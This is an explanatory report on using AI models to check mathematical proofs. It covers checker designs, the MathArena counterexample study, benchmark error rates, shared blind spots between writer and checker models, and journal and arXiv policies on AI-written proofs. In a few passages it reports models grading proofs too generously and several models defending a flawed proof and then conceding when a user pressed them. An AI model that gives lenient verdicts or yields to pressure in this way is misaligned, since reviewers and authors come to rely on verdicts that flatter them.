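Many papers have no Lean proof, particularly in fields where Mathlib lacks the necessary definitions. A language model can read the ordinary prose of such a paper in full, including the routine steps that referees usually skip. Unlike Lean's kernel, however, a model can easily miss an error in a flawed proof. It can also raise a false alarm about a correct one.

### How an AI checker works

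The simplest checker is a model that is given the whole proof and asked whether it is correct. Models tend to do worse as their input gets longer, so more elaborate checkers divide the proof into pieces. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) have a model rewrite the proof as a series of short blocks, each with its own assumptions, conclusion and argument. The model then checks each block separately, assuming the results of earlier blocks. A final step sorts the objections by severity, so that a typo doesn't cause the proof to fail.

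In one flawed competition solution, an early block proved that a certain set cannot contain both *d* and −*d*. A later block used this result as if it meant that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign. That doesn't follow, since the set {1, −2} contains no such pair but has both a positive and a negative number. In a long proof, a reader could easily have forgotten the exact wording of the earlier result, but the checker had the two statements side by side.

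In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) separate finding errors from confirming them. Their system, OSVerify, looks for possible errors in the whole proof, then in each half and each quarter. A second stage classifies each suspected error separately as not real, minor or substantial. One substantial error is enough to reject the proof. This division helps because a specific suspicion is easier to judge than a whole proof. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the same model scored 0.68 when judging whole answers from First Proof and 0.90 when judging specific suspected errors.

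A checker can also ignore the proof and look for a counterexample to the theorem. A counterexample is usually much easier for a person to confirm than a claim that some step is unjustified.

### The MathArena study

MathArena, a project that tests AI on mathematics, used this last method in a study released in October 2026. Tim Gehrunger, one of its authors, describes it on Proofs and Prompts. GPT-6.1 Sol extracted the main theorems from arXiv papers and searched for explicit counterexamples. MathArena verified the counterexamples and sorted them by severity. In an edge case, the author's intention is clear but the literal statement has a gap. A minor error has a simple repair, and a major error requires reworking a central claim.

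| Most serious finding | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 35.7% | 60.6% |
| Edge case | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Minor error | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| Major error | 5.95% | 1.46% |

At the first sample's rate, about eight papers in the second sample would have had major errors, but only two did. These numbers are too small to prove much, but the share of papers with minor errors also fell by almost half, with 200 such papers in the first sample and 22 in the smaller second sample. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the whole change.

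These figures are weak evidence of how many proofs are wrong. A true theorem has no counterexample, so searching for counterexamples cannot reveal a faulty proof of it. In most of the flawed papers in Leslie Lamport's count, the proofs were faulty but the reviewer did not report the results as false.

Gehrunger offers two explanations for the fall. He thinks the more likely one is that papers have improved because some authors now run an AI check before posting and fix what it finds, as many colleagues have told him they do. The other is that AI checks now miss more of the errors, because over a quarter of arXiv papers acknowledged AI use by then and a model may have more trouble finding errors in an AI-generated argument.

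Experts could test whether authors are fixing errors or the model is missing more of them by reading a random sample of papers that the model passed from each period. They should find fewer errors in the later papers if authors are fixing them, and more if the model is missing more. It would be easier to plant similar errors in human-written and AI-written papers and compare how many the model finds in each.

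The second explanation applies less naturally to a counterexample search than to line-by-line checking, because whether a theorem is false doesn't depend on the argument given for it. The explanation could still hold if the model that wrote the paper had already looked for counterexamples, since the false theorems that survived would then be the ones whose counterexamples models have trouble finding.

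### Tests against expert judgments

Measuring how many errors a checker misses requires proofs whose errors are already known. Barkallah and colleagues used the answers that experts had refereed in First Proof's second batch. They dropped one system whose answers each contained many errors, and kept only the remaining answers on which the referees agreed. This left 16 proofs, 13 flawed and 3 correct, with 24 errors in total.

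With GPT-5.5, the block method found about 16 of the 24 errors (66 percent) in a single run. It also raised about five false alarms, so 77 percent of the problems it reported were real. A plain prompt found 54 percent of the errors, and 76 percent of the problems it reported were real. The test included only three correct proofs, too few to show how often a checker would reject a correct one.

The results were worse for full-length papers. Barkallah and colleagues collected 100 arXiv papers containing 109 specific mistakes that their authors had later corrected. A smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, missed about 40 percent of these mistakes even after eight runs. It also reported several problems per paper that matched no known mistake, though some of these may be real errors that the authors never noticed.

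Other tests report missed errors and false alarms for whole proofs. For *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had experts label 888 AI-written proofs, ranging from undergraduate level to doctoral qualifying exams. *SnapJudge* (2026) includes a test on 30 proofs from machine learning papers, each of which conference reviewers had either found a flaw in or described as correct. Nie and colleagues tested OSVerify on First Proof answers, using weak models to imitate problems that are too hard for the checker to solve. That test set contained 59 invalid answers and 35 valid ones, according to Liu's *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026).

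A referee who catches half of the wrong papers doubles the odds that a paper is correct, and the same measure works for these checkers. If a checker misses a share *m* of the flawed proofs and also rejects a share *f* of the correct ones, passing multiplies the odds by

(1 − *f*) / *m*.

| Test | Checker | Flawed proofs missed | Correct proofs rejected | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
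| Kong and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | 27% | 21% | 3.0 |
| Kong and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% | 4% | 1.6 |
| *SnapJudge* | GPT-5.6 Sol | 29% | 15% | 2.9 |
| Nie and colleagues | OSVerify with gpt-oss-120b | 42% | at most 5% | about 2.3 |

On these figures, an AI check is roughly as useful as a referee who catches between a third and two thirds of the wrong papers. The tests differ too much to rank the checkers. Kong and colleagues selected proofs that were hard to judge, so GPT-5.5 would probably do better on ordinary ones. But research papers are longer and harder than exam proofs, which would tend to make AI checks less reliable. None of the tests used the strongest models of late 2026.

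A model can also reach the correct verdict for the wrong reason. Of the flawed proofs in Kong and colleagues' test, GPT-5.5 rejected 73 percent but properly identified and explained the error in only 55 percent. For the 18 percent it rejected without a proper explanation, the verdict is still useful to an editor who only wants a verdict, but the explanation would misdirect an author who has to fix the proof.

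Older models often graded proofs too generously. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared seven AI graders with 48 human experts on university-level proofs. One grader, Llama 4 Maverick, passed 90.2 percent of the proofs, while the humans passed 67.7 percent. Claude Opus 4.5 gave scores up to 0.18 too high on a scale from 0 to 1. Human graders also disagree with each other. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026), two experts graded 48 competition solutions containing deliberately inserted errors. They gave the same mark out of seven only 58 percent of the time, but they agreed with each other more closely than any of 20 models agreed with the expert grades.

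False alarms often come from conventions that mathematicians don't write down. According to *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), models frequently mistake a field's harmless notation for an error because they don't know these conventions. A damaged file can also cause a false alarm. Sienicki and Sienicki describe an apparent error that came from a lost overbar.

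### Using a checker to save expert time

How strict a checker should be depends on what happens to the proofs it rejects. If nobody reads them, mathematics can lose a correct result when the checker wrongly rejects its proof. Nie and colleagues therefore limit the share of valid proofs that the checker may reject, then try to make it reject as many invalid ones as possible before experts read the rest.

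With the limit at 5 percent, OSVerify rejected 58 percent of the invalid First Proof answers, or 62 percent after further training of the stage that confirms errors. A vote among 16 separate verdicts from the same model rejected only 36 percent. These figures are slightly favorable because Nie and colleagues chose the rejection threshold on the same answers they used to test it.

When only one claim in a hundred is correct, as in the earlier example of famous problems, referees spend 800 to 1,000 hours for every correct proof they find. If 10,000 people made such claims, a filter that rejects 58 percent of the wrong papers and 5 percent of the correct ones would leave 4,158 wrong papers and 95 correct ones. Experts would then read about 45 papers for every correct one, which would take about 360 to 450 hours. That is less than half as long as without the filter, but refereeing all these claims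 would still be impractical.

OSVerify has also found errors in research papers when running on stronger models. Nie and colleagues used it to review 11 OpenAI preprints, each claiming to solve a central problem in its area, and it found a nontrivial mistake in every one. Human experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's own models had missed, but the main conclusions still held after revision.

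### Shared blind spots

A checker adds less when it has the same weaknesses as the system that wrote the proof. *QED* (2026), a system for proving open problems, at first used the same model to write and check proofs. The model often missed subtle flaws in its own proofs, even when it checked them in a separate call without access to the reasoning that produced them. The developers then made the checking stage more independent. The paper gives no rates, so the size of the effect is unknown.

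A journal's AI checker may catch few of the flawed proofs it receives if it tends to miss the same errors as the system that wrote them. Suppose an AI system writes 100 flawed proofs, and its own check catches 80 of them before submission. The other 20 go to a journal, which runs a second check that also catches 80 percent of flawed proofs in general. If the two checkers' misses are unrelated, the second catches 16 of the 20 and leaves four. But if the journal uses a similar model, it might catch only five of the 20, even though it would catch 75 of the 80 that were never submitted. That is still 80 percent of the original 100, but 15 flawed proofs get past both checks instead of four.

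The same applies to human-written papers if authors run an AI check before posting, as Gehrunger recommends. A referee who repeats the check with the same model will mostly learn what the author already knew.

Running a checker many times doesn't necessarily help. In Barkallah and colleagues' test on First Proof answers, repeated runs of the plain prompt found almost no additional errors, and the block method improved only from 66 to 71 percent. Switching to another company's model may not be enough either. Liu and two colleagues used AI to prove the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem open for over 55 years. Twelve rounds of checks with models from Anthropic and OpenAI found no error in an early draft. OSVerify, running on the older GPT-5.6 Sol, then found an error that affected three places, and it suggested repairs.

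If each of the twelve rounds had an independent 20 percent chance of catching the error, all twelve would miss it only about 7 percent of the time. Either the error was exceptionally hard for these models to find, or the rounds shared the same weakness. Either way, a thirteenth round of the same kind would probably have helped little. The older model may have succeeded because it searched differently. But one success doesn't show how often that method finds something new, and Liu helped develop OSVerify.

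A test on psychology papers suggests that different AI checkers miss only some of the same errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten papers. The best AI system found 71 and the worst 30, but together the systems found 93. All seven errors that every system missed were deletions of information from the paper. This is a little worrying for mathematics, where a missing argument at the hard step is a typical flaw of AI-written proofs. Litvak did not measure false alarms, and an editor who combines several checkers has to deal with the false alarms from all of them.

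### A person working with a model

Some of the best evidence for combining a person with a model comes from economic theory, where papers also contain proofs. In *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?*, Toda (2026) gave AI systems four published papers with errors he had helped identify or correct.

Gemini, Claude, ChatGPT and a commercial reviewing tool called Refine all failed to find, on their own, an error in a 1985 paper on asset bubbles by the Nobel laureate Jean Tirole, which had over 2,000 citations. Tirole argued that because one quantity tends to zero, the interest rate must approach a certain fixed value. Toda and a colleague had noticed, without using AI, that the interest rate might instead grow without limit. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which did best, objected to some details but called the result and its core logic correct.

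Toda then asked ChatGPT why the interest rate had to approach that value. It identified the step as unjustified, and after several more prompts it produced a counterexample with a complete proof. Toda had turned off ChatGPT's memory and web search, and its counterexample differed from the published one, so he is reasonably confident that it had not simply retrieved the answer.

ChatGPT needed less help with a 1992 paper by Narayana Kocherlakota. Toda asked it to check the proof of Proposition 4, and it found the error at once. The proof assumed that if a sequence never settles down to a limit, it must keep making jumps larger than some fixed size. ChatGPT's counterexample was

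*a*_*t* = sin(log(*t* + 1)).

As *t* grows, this sequence keeps moving between −1 and 1, but the difference between consecutive terms shrinks toward zero. ChatGPT also gave a correct proof of the proposition, and Toda found this proof more elegant than his published correction. But that correction had been public since 2023, so it may have been in the model's training data.

Toda concludes that a competent person working with a leading model can already do better than current peer review. The errors he used had all survived refereeing, but he did not compare the two methods directly, and he knew where each error was, which an ordinary referee would not. Still, ChatGPT found the gap in Tirole's proof after being asked only about one doubtful step, and experienced referees are good at noticing such steps. They could ask a model many of the questions they would normally send to the author.

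Referees would have to be careful with the models' answers. Several models defended a proof at first, then admitted it was flawed when Toda pressed them. He was right each time, so his experiments don't show whether the models would also accept a mistaken objection. A counterexample is safer evidence than an admission, because the referee can check it without trusting the model. Claude proposed a counterexample to Tirole's proposition, but Toda found that it violated one of the proposition's assumptions.

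## Rules proposed for authors and journals

Toda found gaps in published proofs by questioning ChatGPT about them. A referee who uploaded a submitted paper to ChatGPT to do the same would be committing misconduct under the London Mathematical Society's rules, updated in November 2025. Its referees may use AI only to improve the wording of a report they have already written, and they must tell the editor. Authors may use AI to construct and verify proofs, as long as they name the tool and describe what it did. The society presumably wants to protect unpublished work, but the rule prevents referees from using AI to check a proof even when the submitter can't answer their questions.

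### Rules in force

The Annals of Mathematics' *Submission Guidelines* contain the disclosure rule most useful to a referee. Every manuscript must include an AI use declaration. If a model contributed an idea or a proof, the authors must describe the contribution and say where it appears in the paper. A referee can then go straight to those passages and look up the sources they cite. The authors must be human and take full responsibility for the paper, including its correctness and citations. The policy is undated.

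The American Mathematical Society adopted a statement that dates from February 2023, when models could not yet write research-level proofs. Authors must disclose any use of AI to write text, produce images, or collect and analyze data, and the statement suggests doing so in a "Materials and Methods" section, which few mathematics papers have. It doesn't mention proofs, so an author who got the main idea from a model but wrote every sentence personally could honestly think there was nothing to disclose. The machine learning conference ICLR addresses this more directly. Its *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* lists common research tasks and states how necessary it is to disclose AI use in each.

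None of these policies instructs referees to check an AI-written proof differently from any other, so the editor or referee has to decide what to do with the declaration.

A vague declaration of AI use may not help reviewers much. The algorithms conference SODA 2027 required authors to disclose AI use, but Kretschmer, who served on its program committee, considers the rule so vague that it was "effectively useless" (*On AI Disclosures*, 2026). He reports that authors who broke it were rarely disciplined, and that few well-intentioned authors gave enough detail to help a reviewer. At least 12 of the 42 papers assigned to him were low-quality and relied heavily on AI. Six were obviously worthless, but the others were harder to recognize. One of these got good scores from experts who read its polished opening pages but didn't notice that the later proofs had no substance. Another paper's authors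 admitted that they had never read their submission and planned to use the reviews to train their system.

ArXiv has no referees, so its rules concern what people may post. It bans authors for one year for unchecked AI output, and afterwards they may post only papers that a reputable peer-reviewed venue has already accepted, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*. ArXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) that a ban requires "incontrovertible evidence". This includes invented references and comments left in by the model, such as an instruction to fill in the real numbers.

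On October 1, 2026, arXiv began capping individual submissions at two papers per calendar month (Torres 2026, *No. 028*). *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris 2026) calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use advanced AI. In September, arXiv received 40,363 papers across all subjects, about twice as many as two years earlier, and almost 9,000 support requests. In October, the first month of the cap, it received 42,000 papers, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). One month is too short to judge the cap.

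Neither arXiv rule tests whether a proof is correct. A wrong AI-written proof with real references and no leftover comments satisfies both.

### Riehl's norm

Emily Riehl, the journal editor who worries that all AI-written mathematics looks good, proposes a much stricter standard in *A conversation on professional norms in mathematics*. She suggests that mathematicians should not consider an AI-generated text a proof unless it comes with a formalization of all its definitions, theorems and proofs. A proof assistant (a program such as Lean) would have to accept the formalization, and human experts would have to vet both the formalization and the text.

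Riehl labeled this "personal thoughts", and none of the journals above has such a rule. In another talk, she called the idea of computer-formalized proof "very much a minority point of view" among mathematicians.

Under this norm, expert referees would still have to confirm that the statement proved in Lean matches the paper's theorem, and to read the written argument. This would help with cases like OpenAI's Navier–Stokes release, where the Lean proof did not correspond to the written one. But each AI-written paper could take more expert time than a human-written paper does now, unless the referees use the formalization to skip the routine steps.

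Riehl defended the norm in a November 2025 debate on the Lean forum, which is preserved in Buzzard, Rute and colleagues' *Discussion* (2025). She said she was being provocative but was happy to defend the proposal. She argued that a human proof has more evidence behind it than appears in the paper. Somebody can often supply a missing argument, and the theorem is often true even when the written proof contains a mistake. Lamport's count of errors fits this pattern.

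Taken literally, Riehl's norm would have excluded the proof of the Riemann hypothesis when it came out, because Alpöge released it without a written argument. Mathematicians accepted the theorem anyway. Their acceptance doesn't refute the norm because, as Clarke-Doane points out in *Proof and Agreement in Mathematics*, the norm is a policy, not an analysis of what "proof" means. He thinks it more interesting to ask which arguments we ought to accept than which count as proofs by inherited standards. A journal that followed the norm could agree that the Riemann hypothesis is true and still refuse to publish the release as a paper until somebody wrote out the argument.

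### The Leiden Declaration

The most widely endorsed proposal is Alper, Barany and colleagues' *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026). It grew out of a September 2025 conference in Leiden with about 60 participants. A working group of 16 spent eight months writing it, with comments from other mathematicians, and published it on June 2, 2026. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed it. Its recommendations are binding only if a journal or society adopts them.

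Four of the recommendations to authors bear directly on refereeing:

- Papers should have a section disclosing the automated tools and computing resources behind them.
- Human authors alone are responsible for correctness and for complete, accurate citations.
- Authors should actively look for the earlier work that made a result possible, since AI tools often fail to credit it. If they can't attribute something satisfactorily, the paper should say so.
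- Authors should provide formal proofs "where feasible and appropriate".

The third of these goes beyond the journal rules above. OpenAI might have avoided some of the complaints about its August results if specialists had searched for earlier uses of each idea before the release.

The Leiden Declaration also comes closest to asking journals to check AI-written proofs differently. It advises mathematical societies to set standards that address the particular risks of automated techniques. These "might include" requiring a human description of the central arguments, insisting on formal verification when appropriate, and having outsiders review a paper before submission. A human description would help referees who can't find a proof's main structure, as happened with some of the correct answers in First Proof. But the measures are optional, and the declaration leaves it to the societies to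 decide when formal verification is appropriate.

profbachman, in *The Leiden Declaration*, appreciates what it has to say about attribution but objects that its recommendations protect the culture of mathematics more than its values. The recommendations on disclosure and citations are less open to this criticism, because they also help a referee find errors.

### Boldt's demands

In *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations* (2026), Axel Boldt, a mathematician at Metropolitan State University in Minnesota, says he thinks the Leiden Declaration requires too little. He would require a formalization of every result obtained with a language model, along with the exact prompts and the versions of the model and any harness. A human would have to write an explanation that covers the new steps properly, which models often fail to do. The authors would also have to explain why the result matters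 and how it connects to other problems.

He gives two reasons for publishing the prompts. First, if people keep them secret, prompting could become a private art, like the method for solving cubic equations, which sixteenth-century mathematicians hid from each other. Second, publishing them lets others repeat the experiment. A model may produce a different proof each time, but chemists also describe their setup in detail even though chance has some effect on their results.

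Repeating the run could be quite informative for a referee. If the same setup produces ten proofs of a theorem and one disproof, the referee has a definite disagreement to investigate. Agreement among ten similar proofs is weaker evidence than it looks, because they may all share an error.

Companies have met these demands only in part. In July 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, a famous problem about covering the edges of a network with cycles. It also published a Lean formalization and the two-page prompt, which had several agents try different approaches and check one another's work. Boldt praises this release but notes that OpenAI did not reveal which version of the model it used. For the disproof of the unit-distance conjecture in May, OpenAI released a record of the model's reasoning but not the prompt or the exact model version. A Lean proof followed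 a month later.

Boldt also believes that taking responsibility for a proof requires "a complete understanding of all arguments". Many human authors don't meet this standard for the theorems they cite, and Alpöge would not have met it for the Riemann hypothesis. If every step has a Lean proof and the formal statement is known to match the claimed theorem, the author's complete understanding adds little to a reader's confidence in the theorem, though it helps the author explain the argument.

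### What the rules would require of one paper

The paper by Acuaviva and Acuaviva shows how much the rules differ. It presents the automated search for open problems, along with five results in Banach space theory on problems that people chose. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro generated the proofs, and the authors checked and edited them. The proofs fill about 100 pages, and nobody had formalized them when the paper appeared in July 2026.

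| Rule | Status | What it would require of this paper |
|---|---|---|
| American Mathematical Society | In force; statement from February 2023 | Name the tool and how the authors used it |
| London Mathematical Society | In force; updated November 2025 | The same, explicitly including use in proofs |
| Annals of Mathematics | In force; undated | Describe each AI-generated proof and give its location |
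| arXiv | In force; May and October 2026 | Check the output; stay within two submissions that month |
| Leiden Declaration | Proposal; June 2026 | Disclose tools, credit earlier work, formalize where feasible |
| Riehl | Proposal; 2025 | Formalize everything; have experts vet the text and the formalization |
| Boldt | Proposal; August 2026 | Formalize everything; publish prompts, model version and harness; explain the proofs |

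The paper names the model and identifies the AI-generated proofs, and its authors accept responsibility for them, as the rules in force require. It also describes where the proofs came from in much more detail than those rules require, and a referee would find this extra detail most useful. The first four proofs were essentially correct as the model wrote them, although it had misattributed a theorem and called some steps "immediate" that still needed checking. The fifth, which takes up about 50 pages, was incomplete. The model had supplied the structure and most of the technical details, but the human authors had to reorganize it and fill in arguments that were only indicated. A referee with limited time should therefore start with the fifth, which would not have been clear from a bare statement that "ChatGPT contributed to the proofs."

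The model produced a second proof of the first result. The authors left it out of the paper because they had not checked it thoroughly enough, and put it on the project's website instead.

Under Riehl's norm and Boldt's, none of the five results would be ready until someone had formalized them. That may be too strict for this paper, since its authors know the field and could answer a referee's questions. In the forum debate, Jason Rute asked about authors who find a proof with AI but understand it themselves. Riehl replied that a short lemma that is easy in retrospect might need only ordinary prose, and that for longer arguments, authors could formalize the most delicate parts. A 50-page proof whose first version was incomplete seems a good candidate for such partial formalization.

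### Objections to a stricter standard for AI

Timothy Chow, another participant in the debate, first worried that Riehl's norm was a double standard. He asked why an argument's origin should matter if people have properly vetted it. Buzzard and colleagues also record that he had second thoughts two days later. He wrote that most mathematicians see no value in proof assistants but loathe AI-generated proofs, so a double standard might persuade them to use proof assistants as a defense against such proofs.

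Riehl replied that the higher standard was deliberate, because a human proof is backed by more than its text. Boldt answers the charge of unfairness by arguing that people who report AI results do much less work than other mathematicians and should therefore face a higher burden of proof, which would also protect referees from a flood of poor papers. Riehl's answer is better. The amount of work someone put in has no direct bearing on whether the proof is right, but a referee is worse off when no author can fill a gap. That reason doesn't apply to every AI-written proof, though. It would support a rule based on whether the submitter can explain the argument, which would also cover a human author who couldn't.

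Chow also objected that there is no clear line between human and AI proofs. Mathematicians have used computers in proofs for decades, and one of them, Doron Zeilberger, has long credited his computer as a co-author under the name Shalosh B. Ekhad. Chow had also served on a prize committee that considered a proof relying on a notebook for Mathematica, a commercial program. To run the notebook, he needed a paid license and a missing component that he had to request from one of the authors. The committee had reservations but awarded the proof the prize. It is unclear whether that proof would have counted under Riehl's norm. She said she had little experience with such proofs and wanted to hear more from people who did.

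This problem is serious for a rule that requires formalization, because the rule either applies to a paper or doesn't. It matters much less for disclosure. The London Mathematical Society requires authors to declare any AI or general mathematical software they use for substantial parts of the work, so they don't have to decide which of the two they used.

### Who pays for formalization

In the 2025 debate, Rute called Lean a high bar for many fields, where authors would have to formalize the background as well as the new proof. Chow mentioned two mathematicians who had struggled for days to get a Lean proof of a simple fact that a combinatorics paper would normally state without proof. AI has since made formalization much easier, but less so in fields that Mathlib covers poorly. Small groups may also lack access to the best AI systems. The Leiden Declaration warns that AI can disadvantage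 researchers without such access and calls for publicly funded computing.

Terence Tao suggested a compromise in which authors formalize only one intricate part of a paper. They would enter the lemmas it depends on as axioms and justify those lemmas in the usual way, for example by citing earlier papers. Riehl agreed that this made sense in many cases. A referee would still have to check the lemmas, including whether the cited sources contain them, because citing sources that lacked the stated lemma was a common failure in First Proof. This would be much less work than reading the intricate part line by line. Boldt's version also saves authors some work because it does not require them to follow Mathlib's conventions.

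Formalization also creates work for the people who receive the code. Eric Vergo, a former engineer who describes himself as "barely a mathematician", spent about 100 hours having Claude write over 3,000 lines of Lean about a known relationship between two kinds of mathematical object. The code compiled, but he couldn't tell whether the formal statement meant what he intended. He asked whether the Lean community could handle ten such projects a day, or a thousand.

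Kim Morrison, another participant, proposed a format that would make Lean proofs easier to judge. One file would contain only the statement of the main theorem and would use nothing outside Mathlib. A second would contain only the theorem's final proof and could use any other files in the project. A reviewer could then check that the formal statement matches the paper's theorem by reading one short file. Journals could adopt this rule with little extra work for authors, but it works only when Mathlib already has all the definitions in the statement.

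### Undisclosed use

Any rule that applies only to AI-written proofs depends on submitters admitting that they used AI. Chow predicted that most people would lie if doing so spared them "months of hard labor" with a proof assistant. Rute had already met a mathematician with a new PhD who got a key idea for his thesis from an AI model and did not want to admit it.

Acuaviva and Acuaviva see a similar problem in how mathematicians assign credit. If mathematicians value a theorem less because AI helped prove it, but can't easily detect AI use, they penalize the authors who disclose it. The pressure is greatest on young researchers, whose careers may depend on a few results. Acuaviva and Acuaviva would judge a theorem on its mathematical merits and still require authors to explain how they found it. Tao likewise wanted to encourage disclosure, because mathematicians who secretly use AI are in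 a weak position to criticize amateurs who submit bad AI-written proofs.

Faster formalization makes a strict rule easier to enforce, even if detection doesn't improve. Suppose a journal requires formalization only for AI-written proofs and bans anyone who hides AI use for a year. If formalizing a paper takes three months, an author who cares only about lost time does better by hiding AI use unless the chance of being caught is above 3/12, or 25 percent. If formalizing takes two weeks, the threshold falls to 2/52, or about 4 percent. A journal could also remove this reason to lie by requiring the same formalization from everyone, though authors who don't use AI would then have to spend the time too.

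Supporters of disclosure rules usually reply that a rule can help without catching everyone, because honest authors will give referees useful information and an author who signs a false declaration has clearly broken a rule. Kretschmer considers mandatory disclosure part of the solution to the problems he saw at SODA, though he does not claim it would solve all of them. His experience suggests that journals should ask specific questions, such as which proofs a model wrote and who has read them in full, and should act when the answers turn out to be false.

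### Replacing journals

Goldman would rather give up on journals than write new rules for them. He considers five functions of journals, and thinks arXiv already serves two of them by making results available and establishing who proved them first. He trusts AI to check proofs more than he trusts human referees, including himself, and says he will no longer spend hours checking papers by hand, particularly for journals that forbid him to use AI. Mathematicians also hear about important papers long before a journal accepts them. The median wait for acceptance is 12.2 months at *Advances in Mathematics* and 17 months at the *Annals of Applied Probability*. The remaining function is to measure quality for hiring and promotion. Goldman wants to change that system but admits he has "no clue" how.

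The Leiden Declaration calls on mathematical organizations to demand that results continue to appear in peer-reviewed venues, and accepts press releases and blog posts only as a supplement. It does not explain where the referees would come from if submissions keep growing.

Goldman is right that a journal's approval has never guaranteed correctness, but AI audits also miss many flawed proofs. Someone would also have to run the audits, record the results and decide what to do when audits disagreed, which is much of what an editor does now. ArXiv's penalty for unchecked AI output depends on journals, because a banned author must get a paper through peer review before posting again.
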